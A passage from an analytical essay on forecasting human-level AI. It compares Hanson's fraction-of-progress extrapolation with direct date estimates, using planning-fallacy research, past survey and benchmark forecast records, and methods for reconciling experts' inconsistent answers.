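| Academic tasks for the coming week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 1.8 | 74 years |
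| Other tasks for the coming week | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 1.8 | 74 years |
| School project, next two weeks | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 1.2 | 47 years |
| Computer tutorial, control group | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.2 | 49 years |
| Sydney Opera House | about 6 years | about 16 years | 2.7 | 107 years |

The students' figures leave out projects still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking, so the true overruns were somewhat larger. Even so, a correction of this size turns 40 years into only 47 to 74. Reaching the 380 years that a 5% answer implies would take an overrun factor of more than nine. Only the Opera House's overrun would stretch 40 years past the century that Hanson gave as his minimum, and that project is famous because it overran so badly.

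The right correction for AI may be smaller still. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the time people spend working on a task from the date they finish it. People are less prone to underestimate the working time, and they miss the date largely because of interruptions, competing activities and procrastination. A research field with thousands of members can lose its funding, but it doesn't stop when one member is busy with something else.

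Most researchers who answer the direct question also have no plan for building human-level AI. They are forecasting what other people will do, and observers make different mistakes from people predicting their own work. In the last of the five studies, 123 new students each read about one student from the control group and predicted when that person would finish the tutorial. They predicted 8.5 days on average, against an actual 6.8, so they overestimated by more than the students themselves had underestimated. Observers who had read only the past record predicted 8.8 days, and those who had read only the student's plans still predicted 8.0, so most of their caution came from being observers rather than from knowing the record.

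AI researchers do some of the work they are forecasting and observe the rest, so these results don't show whether their direct answers are too early or too late. A forecaster who moves those answers later to correct for the planning fallacy assumes that the researchers think like the students who had a tutorial to finish.

### Listing the parts

Hanson's expectation that details reveal obstacles gets more support from experiments on *unpacking*, which means listing the parts of something before judging the whole. The idea comes from *support theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler's 1994 account of how people judge probabilities. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, summarise it with the example of death from disease. When people are asked how likely this is, they think of a few typical causes, such as cancer and heart attacks, and judge by the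 evidence for those. A description that lists diabetes, influenza and pneumonia as well as "any other disease" can remind them of causes they would have neglected, and so raise their estimate.

In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested whether listing the parts of a task changes how long people expect it to take. They asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, and had some of them first list everyone they planned to buy for. Those who made a list gave longer estimates overall. A veteran who remembers everything the subfield has failed to do is in a similar position to the shoppers who made a list.

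However, the effect depends on what is in the list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry on a computer. Estimates were lower when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface "among other things" than when it listed nothing. They were higher when it mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slower to insert, than when it mentioned italics and boldface. They were also higher than with no list, as expected, but that difference was not statistically significant. It also mattered whether the step came early or late in the task. In a study of 101 students who imagined getting ready for a date, those reminded of an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, expected to need longer than those reminded of a late one, putting on their chosen outfit. In a further study, mentioning typical steps that people would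 have thought of anyway had no effect.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues think a list narrows people's attention to the items on it. If so, a robotics researcher who has just thought about failed attempts to fold towels will give a smaller fraction than one who has just thought about warehouse robots, even if both know the same facts about the field.

Some kinds of detail make people more optimistic. Wiese and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Buehler and Griffin in which people who made detailed, concrete plans expected to finish sooner. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy*, that study also used Christmas shopping, and the plans covered where, when and how people would shop. Listing the gift recipients, by contrast, made people expect to take longer. The list draws attention to the amount of work, whereas the plan describes the work getting done.

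This contrast supports Hanson's view, because the fraction question is about the amount of work, not a plan. But another explanation is possible. Carney (2023), in a conference poster, reports that unpacking lengthened time estimates only under *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance events rather than gaps in the forecaster's knowledge. Much of the uncertainty about human-level AI comes from such gaps, since nobody knows which problems remain, so a longer list of known problems might not change researchers' estimates much.

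Support theory also implies that pollsters could make the forecast date earlier or later by choosing what to unpack. The theory predicts that people will give a higher chance of human-level AI by 2060 if the question adds "through larger language models, brain emulation, a new learning method or any other route". It also predicts that they will give a higher chance of failure by 2060 if the question lists unsolved problems in robotics, memory and reasoning. An answer that changes after unpacking has therefore not necessarily become more accurate.

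### A near past and a distant endpoint

Hanson's near and far modes come from construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope introduced in 1998. According to the theory, people think about an event more abstractly the further away it is. Someone moving house next year may think about a new start in life, but the day before the move they think about boxes and keys.

The theory implies that asking for more detail may help less with long-range forecasts. *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* (Moher, 2012) reports five studies in which unpacking changed estimates less for tasks in the distant future than for tasks close at hand. Moher attributes this to people thinking about the steps in a distant task abstractly. If a few weeks or months can weaken the effect, listing the steps to an event several decades away may do very little. An AI researcher asked to break down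 the route to HLMI might give a list as vague as the original idea.

The fraction question partly avoids this difficulty because it asks about work already done. But it also asks for the distance from the starting point to human level, and nobody in the subfield has seen that endpoint. If a subfield has made progress *p* over a total distance *D*, the researcher reports *f* = *p*/*D*, and the projection for the whole distance is

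*T*/*f* = *T* × *D*/*p*.

The researcher remembers *p* but has to imagine *D*, and a twofold error in either changes the estimated total time by a factor of two. For example, a researcher who says 5% after twenty years implies a total of 400 years. If the true distance is twice what the researcher imagines, because of problems that nobody has met yet, the total should be 800 years. If the researcher has forgotten half of the progress, it should be 200. Failing to foresee obstacles therefore makes the fraction answer too optimistic, as it does with a project plan. This outside view still contains an inside-view judgement, the estimate of *D*, and the result depends on it as heavily as on *p*.

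Wiese and colleagues tested another technique that starts from the endpoint, in which people plan backwards from the last step before the goal to the present. In four experiments, backward planners predicted later completion dates than people who planned forwards or in any order they liked. The fourth experiment also recorded when people finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Participants reported that planning backwards gave them new insights, and the measures suggested that it drew their attention to obstacles and interruptions. However, the tasks, such as getting ready for a dinner date, had a last step that everyone could picture, whereas AI researchers disagree about what the last step would be.

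### What people remember of the past

If people misremember past rates, a projection from those memories will be wrong even if nothing changes. Some psychologists attribute the planning fallacy to this kind of error. They argue that people do consult the past but remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were.

Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, examined how the order and grouping of questions affect people's estimates of how long past events lasted. In their first study, 381 people heard a song and a radio news report, with a questionnaire in between, without knowing that they would be asked about times. They then estimated the length of each part, followed by the length of the whole session. Their estimates for the three parts added up to about 19% more than the true length, while their estimate for the whole was about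 15% too short (both figures are converted from the average logarithms in the paper). People didn't make these answers agree, even though they gave them one after another. Neither method was clearly better, since the errors were of similar size.

The order of the recordings also affected the estimates. People tended to overestimate the length of the news report, and those who heard and estimated it first gave answers about 16% longer overall than those who started with the song. Only their estimates for the song were unaffected, perhaps because music players display track lengths and people have learned how long songs last. In another study, Roy and colleagues told participants the correct length of the first film in a series. This changed the direction of the errors in later estimates but did not make those estimates more accurate.

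AI researchers get no such feedback on how far their subfield has moved towards human level. The fractions they give may therefore be influenced by the first number that comes to mind, such as Hanson's own published estimate if they had seen it.

Roy and colleagues also mention earlier findings that people judge relative durations well even when they misjudge absolute ones. If this carries over to rates of progress, researchers may know that the last ten years brought more progress than the ten before, but have a poor idea of the percentage covered. Their answers about acceleration would then be more trustworthy than their estimates of the fraction covered. That would support forecasters who expect progress to speed up, since most respondents to the 2016 survey reported acceleration.

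### Many estimates instead of one

Breaking a forecast into parts can improve it because independent errors partly cancel, as they do when forecasters pool many people's answers. If ten equally large parts each have an independent error of 50%, their total has an error of about 16%. But if all the specialists estimating the parts make the same error, such as underestimating the last stage of the work, that error remains in the total.

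Roy and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt asked people to estimate the parts of a future task separately. The sum of the parts was more accurate than a single estimate when people tended to underestimate the whole task, but it was too long when their estimates for the whole were unbiased. Estimating the parts lengthened the forecast in both situations, so it helped only when the original forecast was too short. Hanson and his critics disagree about whether the direct answers about AI are too short.

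A date calculated from one expert's fraction rests on a single uncertain number, so there are no other errors to cancel its own. Errors can cancel across answers from many subfields, but the result depends on how the forecaster combines them. Suppose ten subfields would each really need 100 years, and the experts' estimates scatter around that figure, typically by a factor of two either way. The median estimate will usually be close to 100 years, while the largest will typically be about 280 and the smallest about 35. A forecaster who believes that human-level AI has to wait for the slowest subfield will probably pick the estimate with the most pessimistic error, and one who expects the fastest subfield's method to solve the rest will probably pick the one with the most optimistic error. Hanson's use of the typical answer avoids both mistakes, but it gives little information about when the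 last subfield will finish.

### From student projects to decades of research

The experiments concern tasks that one person can finish in hours or weeks, usually with a deadline, which strongly affected when the students finished. Those who had two weeks for the tutorial took 9.1 days on average, and those who had one week took 4.3. HLMI has no deadline, and no single person controls when it arrives, so numerical corrections from these studies should go into an AI forecast only as rough illustrations. The way people think seems more likely to transfer. They concentrate on whatever the question brings to mind, and they easily hold a general belief that contradicts their forecast for a particular case.

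Wiese and colleagues cite evidence that *reference class forecasting*, an outside view that bases a prediction on how a set of comparable projects turned out, has reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects. But they add that such a set is seldom easy to find. Yudkowsky likewise recommends asking how long past projects took, provided the new one is broadly similar to them. A city planning a railway can look up dozens of finished railways, whereas the fraction question relies on one unfinished project, the researcher's own subfield, and assumes that the rest will go at the same speed. It is an outside view in that it ignores plans, but it lacks the completed cases that make reference class forecasting useful.

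Its critics reply that the next decades will not resemble the last ones, but the planning studies give a reason to be wary of this. Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain a time when they had finished a project late and a time when a friend had. Independent raters judged that the students gave more temporary and more specific causes for their own lateness than for their friend's. Such explanations make a bad record seem irrelevant to the next attempt. A researcher gives the same kind of explanation by saying that the subfield moved slowly only because computers were slow.

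A convenient explanation can still be true. Buehler and colleagues allow that some of the students may really have been late for unusual reasons, and the growth in computing power is documented, unlike the events in a student's account of a bad week. If the computing explanation is right, the subfields that benefit most from computation should have sped up most, which can be checked. The few answers Hanson collected later loosely fit this prediction. His respondents in language, robotics and big data analysis reported recent acceleration, while Rossi, whose field was constraint reasoning, saw a slowdown.

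## How the two kinds of answer have fared

Some of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with events. Since 2016, experts have predicted dates for dozens of narrow achievements, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and many of those dates have passed. A fraction answer doesn't give a date, but if progress is constant, it implies how far a subfield should have got by now. Most predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future, and events have refuted only the oldest predictions.

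### Language, analogy and grasping

If the pace that Hanson's respondents described had continued unchanged, their subfields would have reached these points by 2026.

| Subfield and respondent | Covered in 20 years | Implied position in 2026 | Implied date of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% | 2093 |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% | 2392 |
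| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | under 1% | under 1.6% | after 3990 |

Kautz and Dollar both said progress was accelerating, so assuming a constant rate doesn't quite match their forecasts. If the pace in Kautz's field grew by 10% a year, his answer would imply that the field reaches human level in about 2038.

Language seems to have moved much faster than the table's figures imply. According to AI Impacts, Peter Norvig agreed with Cardie in 2014 and thought the field still had far to go on deeper question answering. ChatGPT came out eight years later. Alexander's 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that judges credited it with five milestones from the AI Impacts surveys, three of which concerned answering questions, including open-ended ones and ones with no definite correct answer. At Cardie's rate, the whole field would have advanced eight percentage points in those eight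 years.

The constant rate can be right only if language is still just a third of the way to human level, or 15% on Kautz's figures. If it is at 60%, the average pace since 2013 has been three times Cardie's, and if it is at 90%, more than five times. No test measures the true percentage, because none covers the whole subfield. Alexander's judges did not think AI could yet translate as well as a fluent amateur or handle phone banking as well as a person. In the November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, Zvi still calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

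Mitchell's subfield has no milestone of its own in the surveys. The nearest well-known test is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few small coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Scores rose slowly at first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. At that pace, scores would have reached 7.5% by 2026. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

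A 97.5% score doesn't show that AI has nearly mastered analogical reasoning, because the puzzles share one format and have exact answers, and a program may solve them using a rule the designer never intended. People also draw analogies between legal cases or historical events without anyone telling them which examples to compare. Still, anyone who had extrapolated four years of ARC scores in 2024 would have been badly wrong within two years, and the 2392 date comes from the same kind of calculation.

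The pessimists have done best in robotics. The surveys did not ask about grasping itself, but they did ask about folding laundry and assembling Lego, which both require it. The 2016 respondents gave even odds of folding laundry by about 2021 and of assembling any Lego set by 2026. Alexander's judges had seen neither by 2023, and the 2022 respondents had moved the laundry date to 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts with figures up to February 2026, still describes robotics as lagging. Dollar's "under 1%" was a better guide to the difficulty than the machine-learning researchers' dates. It is less clear whether grasping now stands at 1.6% or 20%, and a missed laundry date is not enough to decide between them.

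The fractions therefore seem to put these subfields in roughly the right order, with language ahead and grasping far behind. This is weak evidence, since a random ordering of three subfields would be right one time in six. Hanson also needs the fractions to give the right rate, and for language the constant rate looks much too slow.

### The 2016 and 2022 milestones

The 2016 survey asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. For each task, Alexander compared the median date for a 50% chance with the year AI first did it, if it had. AI had done eleven of the tasks by 2023. He counted six forecasts as too early and six as too late, and concluded that the experts had no consistent bias. His table, however, shows six tasks ahead of schedule and seven or eight behind, depending on whether half a year counts. Only one task, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, had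 fallen outside the experts' 90% range.

Levermore (2023) scored the same answers by a different method in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, while the experts' answers implied about nine. He also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

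| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 |
| Forecasts shuffled among tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore soon changed his verdict on two tasks, and the experts' score worsened to 0.21. That is less impressive than the table suggests, because the experts expected about 28% of the tasks to be feasible by then, and giving every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22 on Levermore's original verdicts. The shuffled forecasts did much worse, but they were a single random draw, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. So the experts had a good idea of how many tasks would become feasible in six years but only a slight idea of which ones. Levermore scored them a little harshly, because he rounded most probabilities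 down. He found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

The 2022 answers did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived before their median dates and none after. The absence of late milestones means little, because the earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023.

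The nine milestones that AI reached early still count against the forecasts. The 2022 respondents expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had reached that standard in 2019. They expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple algorithms in Python in 2025, but it had done both in 2021. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about tasks that AI had already mastered, but that doesn't explain their errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed, for which they had predicted waits of four to ten years. The correlation between the expected and actual order of the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2.

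However, these nine mistakes were not independent. ChatGPT accounts for five of them, so a researcher who failed to foresee it would have got all five wrong.

Alexander suspects that respondents predict a wait that sounds reasonable, regardless of the year in which they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. Without new information it should not have moved, and if respondents had repeated the same wait it would have moved six years. This habit could make the same people's forecasts look good in 2016 and bad in 2022. If he is right, the good result in 2016 was partly luck, which is a reason not to rely on it as evidence of skill.

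A new scoring could change the results again, because by the end of 2026 the 2016 median dates will have passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, including 17 of the 21 that Alexander marked as not yet done. Nine of those 17 have a median date of 2026, among them assembling Lego, beating the best humans in a 5-kilometre race and composing a Top 40 song. If AI still can't do one of these nine tasks when the year ends, the forecast for that task will have been too early.

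The biggest errors in the other direction may be in mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems of the standard of top journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. Zvi writes that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If mathematicians accept the proof and the judges accept a result with a human co-author, the milestone arrived 40 years earlier than the 2016 respondents expected.

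Whether a forecast is judged correct also depends on who judges it. *Atari early* counts an Atari milestone as met early, while Alexander's table lists it as unmet in 2023. His tables are also inconsistent about whether AI had learned to transcribe speech as well as a human. The survey asked what a well-resourced lab *could* do within a year if it chose to, so a task may look late only because no lab has tried it. The organisers of the Angry Birds contest have cited the survey as pressure to do better.

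Some later milestones are still unresolved. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help.

### Forecasting test scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted progress on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Progress was much faster, and they underestimated it again in the follow-up contest for 2023.

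A larger test followed in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others *superforecasters*, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that language models later achieved.

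| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The three questions aren't independent, since better language models raise all three scores at once, and a single misjudgement about those models would produce all three errors. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give the combined result a 1-in-700 chance. The experts were less wrong here, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in Steinhardt's 2023 contest experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

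The same thing happened at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

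The institute says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, but that the problems change over time and scores on later sets may be lower. A comment under the article says GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems in the set. The four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. If the 15 were a random sample of hard problems, a model that solves five could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts clearly got the score wrong, but five problems are weak evidence of how far they misjudged the model's ability.

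Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters did better if they expected human-level AI soon. The 421 respondents, mostly junior and recruited through X and a newsletter, forecast where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
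| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

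The medians were close on most benchmarks, too low on revenue by almost half, and too high on public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth many respondents expected would have produced at most $19 billion.

### Dates for human-level AI

People have predicted human-level AI since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is close to what AI Impacts now calls full automation of labor. He was wrong, as was everyone else whose date has passed. But any prediction that comes due before human-level AI arrives has to fail, so the record so far can only show which predictions were too early, not how many will prove too late.

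In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for other signs of skill in 95 such predictions. They found that experts contradicted one another considerably and that their dates looked much like those of non-experts and like past failures. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that errors in the 2012 analysis make the comparison with non-experts doubtful. AI Impacts thinks the dates lean early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and because short forecasts are more likely to be published. It roughly judges the first effect to be around two decades and the second less than one, since nobody knows the true date and the effects can't be measured.

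Current forecasts at least change in response to events. According to Portfolio, the expected wait for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. If respondents always gave the same comfortable number of years, it would have stayed at 45. But the forecasting site Metaculus, where hundreds of people can revise their estimates at any time, gives some reason to doubt that respondents adjusted by the right amount.

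Alexander followed a Metaculus question about when an AI would be able to pass a university entrance test, play video games and hold a convincing conversation. The median started at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, before falling sharply in April 2022, when Google published results for a larger language model. Those results mainly confirmed a trend that many forecasters already expected to continue. If the 2023 estimate was right, the estimate from three years earlier was off by 25 years.

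The median forecast on a harder Metaculus question, which also requires robotic skills, has moved in both directions too. According to 80,000 Hours, it was 50 years away in 2020. In February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than the forecast from a year before. By July 2026 Metaculus showed October 2032.

The AI Futures Project has changed its mind about as often. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing the scenario. The group kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved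 the dates slightly earlier. By November 2026 the group had returned to 2027. It had decided that AI was speeding up research much more than its August model allowed, so it now thought the assumption it had lowered in December 2025 was too low.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the latest change but thinks many forecasters were correcting their own failure to update months earlier. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The scenario's central claims concern 2027 and later, so none has resolved yet. The revisions show how sensitive the group's dates are to one hard-to-measure quantity. A forecaster who abandons a year and later returns to it has not shown much foresight, even if that year turns out to be right.

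### From a missed milestone to a later date

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated near-term progress on language and mathematics. This doesn't necessarily mean that their dates for human-level AI are also too late, or that they are off by a similar proportion.

The 2022 survey shows the problem with using errors in milestone forecasts to correct the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For the five milestones that ChatGPT met, respondents had predicted an average wait of 6.6 years, but the actual wait was three months, so their forecasts were too long by a factor of about 26. Their pooled date for HLMI was 2060, 38 years away. Dividing that wait by 26 gives less than a year and a half, which means HLMI should have arrived around the end of 2023. The 2016 survey would have suggested no correction, since its milestone forecasts were too early about as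 often as they were too late.

The milestones are better evidence about the extrapolated fractions. When a system answers open-ended questions decades earlier than a constant rate of progress would predict, that suggests the rate for language has changed, because the milestone and the fraction concern the same subfield. This doesn't apply to robotic grasping, where the dated forecasts were too optimistic. If the date of HLMI depends on progress in the slowest subfield, a large error about language may hardly affect it.

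Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey provides a more direct test by comparing respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of results gave almost no reason to prefer one set of dates. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future scores and still disagree about timelines if they disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil differ in this way. Even the survey's organisers describe HLMI differently. Epoch AI says it seems to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limits it to cognitive tasks.

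Even these optimistic forecasters underestimated revenue, which may be a better guide to real-world usefulness than benchmarks are. That is some evidence for earlier dates, and especially against Hanson's newer argument from AI's small share of income. But Erdil's model of gradually slowing growth would also start with a year of rapid growth from a small base.

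## How to confront experts with their own inconsistent answers

The record of past forecasts does not settle whether a date for AI as a whole or a fraction for one subfield deserves more trust. When the same expert gives both and they conflict, an analyst can ask the expert to choose between the answers, average them, or adjust them as little as possible until they are consistent.

### Asking the expert to choose

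Suppose a robotics researcher says that human-level AI is 40 years away, that her subfield has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, and that she has seen no acceleration. To compare these answers, the interviewer has to assume that human-level AI will arrive when her subfield reaches human level, and that the past trend in its pace will continue. Under these assumptions, any two of her answers contradict the third.

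| Answers she keeps | What they imply | Answer she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, no acceleration | Human-level AI is 380 years away | 40 years |
| 40 years, no acceleration | Her subfield has already covered a third of the distance | 5% |
| 40 years, 5% | The pace has been growing by about 6.8% a year | No acceleration |

She may find a growth rate hard to judge, so the interviewer can ask a simpler question: "At this pace, your subfield will have covered 15% of the distance in 40 years. Will there be human-level AI by then?" If she says no, she should give a later date. If she says yes because she expects a method from another subfield to solve grasping, she rejects the assumption that connected her answers and can keep all three. She can also keep them if she expects the pace to increase, since she reported only on past progress. The interviewer should then ask what will cause the change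 and when it should become visible, because her answer will be a forecast that people can check within a few years.

If an expert has to give up one of her answers, probability theory doesn't determine which one. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained in 1954 that the theory helps people detect inconsistencies but not decide how to remove them. In practice, he wrote, people give up the opinions they feel unsure of and keep the ones they feel sure of.

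An interviewer can find out how sure an expert is of each answer by asking for a range around it before mentioning any conflict. Lindley and colleagues did this with a man who had estimated his chances of eventually dying from cancer, heart disease, stroke, other natural causes and unnatural causes. His five probabilities added up to 83%. They spread the missing 17 points over all five, adding the most where his range was widest.

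Ranges may also show that the answers conflict less than the single numbers suggest. If the robotics researcher expects AI to arrive in 20 to 120 years and puts her fraction between 3% and 15%, the fraction implies a wait of 113 to 647 years at a constant pace. A wait of about 115 years fits both answers, although it is near the edge of each range.

The expert's reason for changing an answer may be more informative than the new number. She might say that she made up the 5% on the spot, that 40 years is what everyone at her conferences says, or that better simulators have greatly cut the time it takes to train a robot. Other specialists can confirm or reject the last of these, because it is a claim about her field. The interviewer should write down the original answers, the revised ones and the reason in her own words.

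This method can also produce the answer the interviewer wants, because pointing out a contradiction puts more pressure on people than only asking a question. An interviewer who shares Hanson's view will be tempted to tell the expert that her fraction implies 380 years, and she may then move her date towards that number simply because she has just heard it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. An interviewer with short timelines could show her only the second or third row of the table. A computer or an interviewer with no stake in the result should show her all three rows in random order.

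Making answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them better. If the researcher based her 5% on twenty years of experience and her 40 years on hearsay, raising the 5% to a third would make her answers worse. The two would then agree, and anyone who saw only the revised answers could mistake them for two independent reasons to expect AI in 40 years.

### Two readings of one quantity

Lindley and colleagues accept that an analyst could often ask people to resolve their inconsistencies in whatever way they find most appropriate. They prefer an explicit model because the analyst then has to state what information the resolution requires. They compare the problem to that of a surveyor whose measured angles and distances contradict geometry. The surveyor treats each measurement as slightly wrong and uses the laws of geometry to estimate the true positions. Lindley and colleagues likewise treat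 a person's answers as slightly wrong readings of an underlying opinion, and use the laws of probability to estimate that opinion.

Lindley and colleagues give an example close to the AI case, in which someone estimates the chance of a major energy crisis in the next decade, first by imagining specific scenarios and then by using an economic model. They say that, formally, it makes no difference whether the two estimates come from one person using two methods or from two people.

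For AI timelines, it makes sense to work with the logarithm of the waiting time, because a respondent who is wrong about a fraction is usually wrong by some factor, such as two. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the logarithms of the two waits, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the standard deviations of their errors. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the best combined estimate gives each reading a weight inversely proportional to its variance:

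*x* = (*x*₁/*s*₁² + *x*₂/*s*₂²) / (1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²).

For the robotics researcher, the two readings are 40 years from the direct question and 380 years from the fraction.

| Assumption about the errors | Combined wait |
|---|---|
| Equal standard deviations | 123 years |
| Fraction answer has twice the standard deviation | 63 years |
| Direct answer has twice the standard deviation | 242 years |
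| Fraction answer has twice the standard deviation, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 40 years |

Hanson trusts the fraction "somewhat more", which would put his combined estimate above 123 years. We can't use the formula to check whether he is right, because the analyst has to supply the standard deviations, but it does show how much the combined estimate depends on them.

In the last row, the fraction answer has no influence. With those figures, its error is the direct answer's error plus independent noise, so it adds no information. Some correlation is likely when one person gives both answers, because the same idea of human-level ability affects both. Lindley and colleagues found that correlated errors usually change the combined value little but greatly reduce its precision. In their energy example, combining the answers tripled the precision if the errors were independent but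 raised it by only 50% if they had a correlation of 0.5, while the combined probability was 67% in both cases. Correlation matters more to the combined value in the AI example because the two answers are so far apart and one is noisier.

The choice of scale matters for the same reason. With equal weights, averaging the logarithms gives 123 years, but averaging the years themselves gives 210. Converting each wait into a yearly rate of progress and averaging the rates corresponds to 72 years. The analyst has to judge on which scale the errors are most nearly the same size, because no scale is correct by definition.

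The size of the gap also suggests that the readings probably have typical errors larger than a factor of two, or that at least one is biased. Two unbiased readings with typical errors of a factor of two would differ by a factor of 9.5 or more only about one time in fifty. If we estimate the noise from the gap itself, each reading has a typical error of nearly a factor of five, and the combined estimate of 123 years has a one-standard-deviation range from 40 to 380 years, which is as wide as the gap between the two readings.

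These calculations assume normally distributed errors, which always make the midpoint the most likely value when the readings are equally noisy. Lindley's later paper *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983) argues instead for *t*-distributions, which allow for more frequent large errors. With the most extreme of these and a typical error of about a factor of two, the combined distribution has two peaks, near 51 and 300 years, and a dip at 123. This seems more sensible when the answers are so far apart, because the most likely explanation is that one of them is badly wrong, which a single compromise date would hide.

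A bias that affects both answers is a more serious problem for the method. Suppose the true wait is 200 years, but the researcher underestimates what human-level ability involves, and this halves both of her estimates. With no other noise, her direct answer is 100 years and her fraction also implies 100, so combining them does not reduce the error. For the same reason, the agreement at 2056 between the median direct and fraction answers in the 2016 survey is not strong evidence that 2056 is right.

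### Whose opinion the average describes

Even a perfect combination of this kind recovers only what the expert thinks. Lindley and colleagues call this the *internal approach*, because it assumes that a person has coherent probabilities that answering distorts. If many AI researchers had no view about human-level AI before somebody asked them, as Grace and Alexander suspect, there is no underlying opinion to recover.

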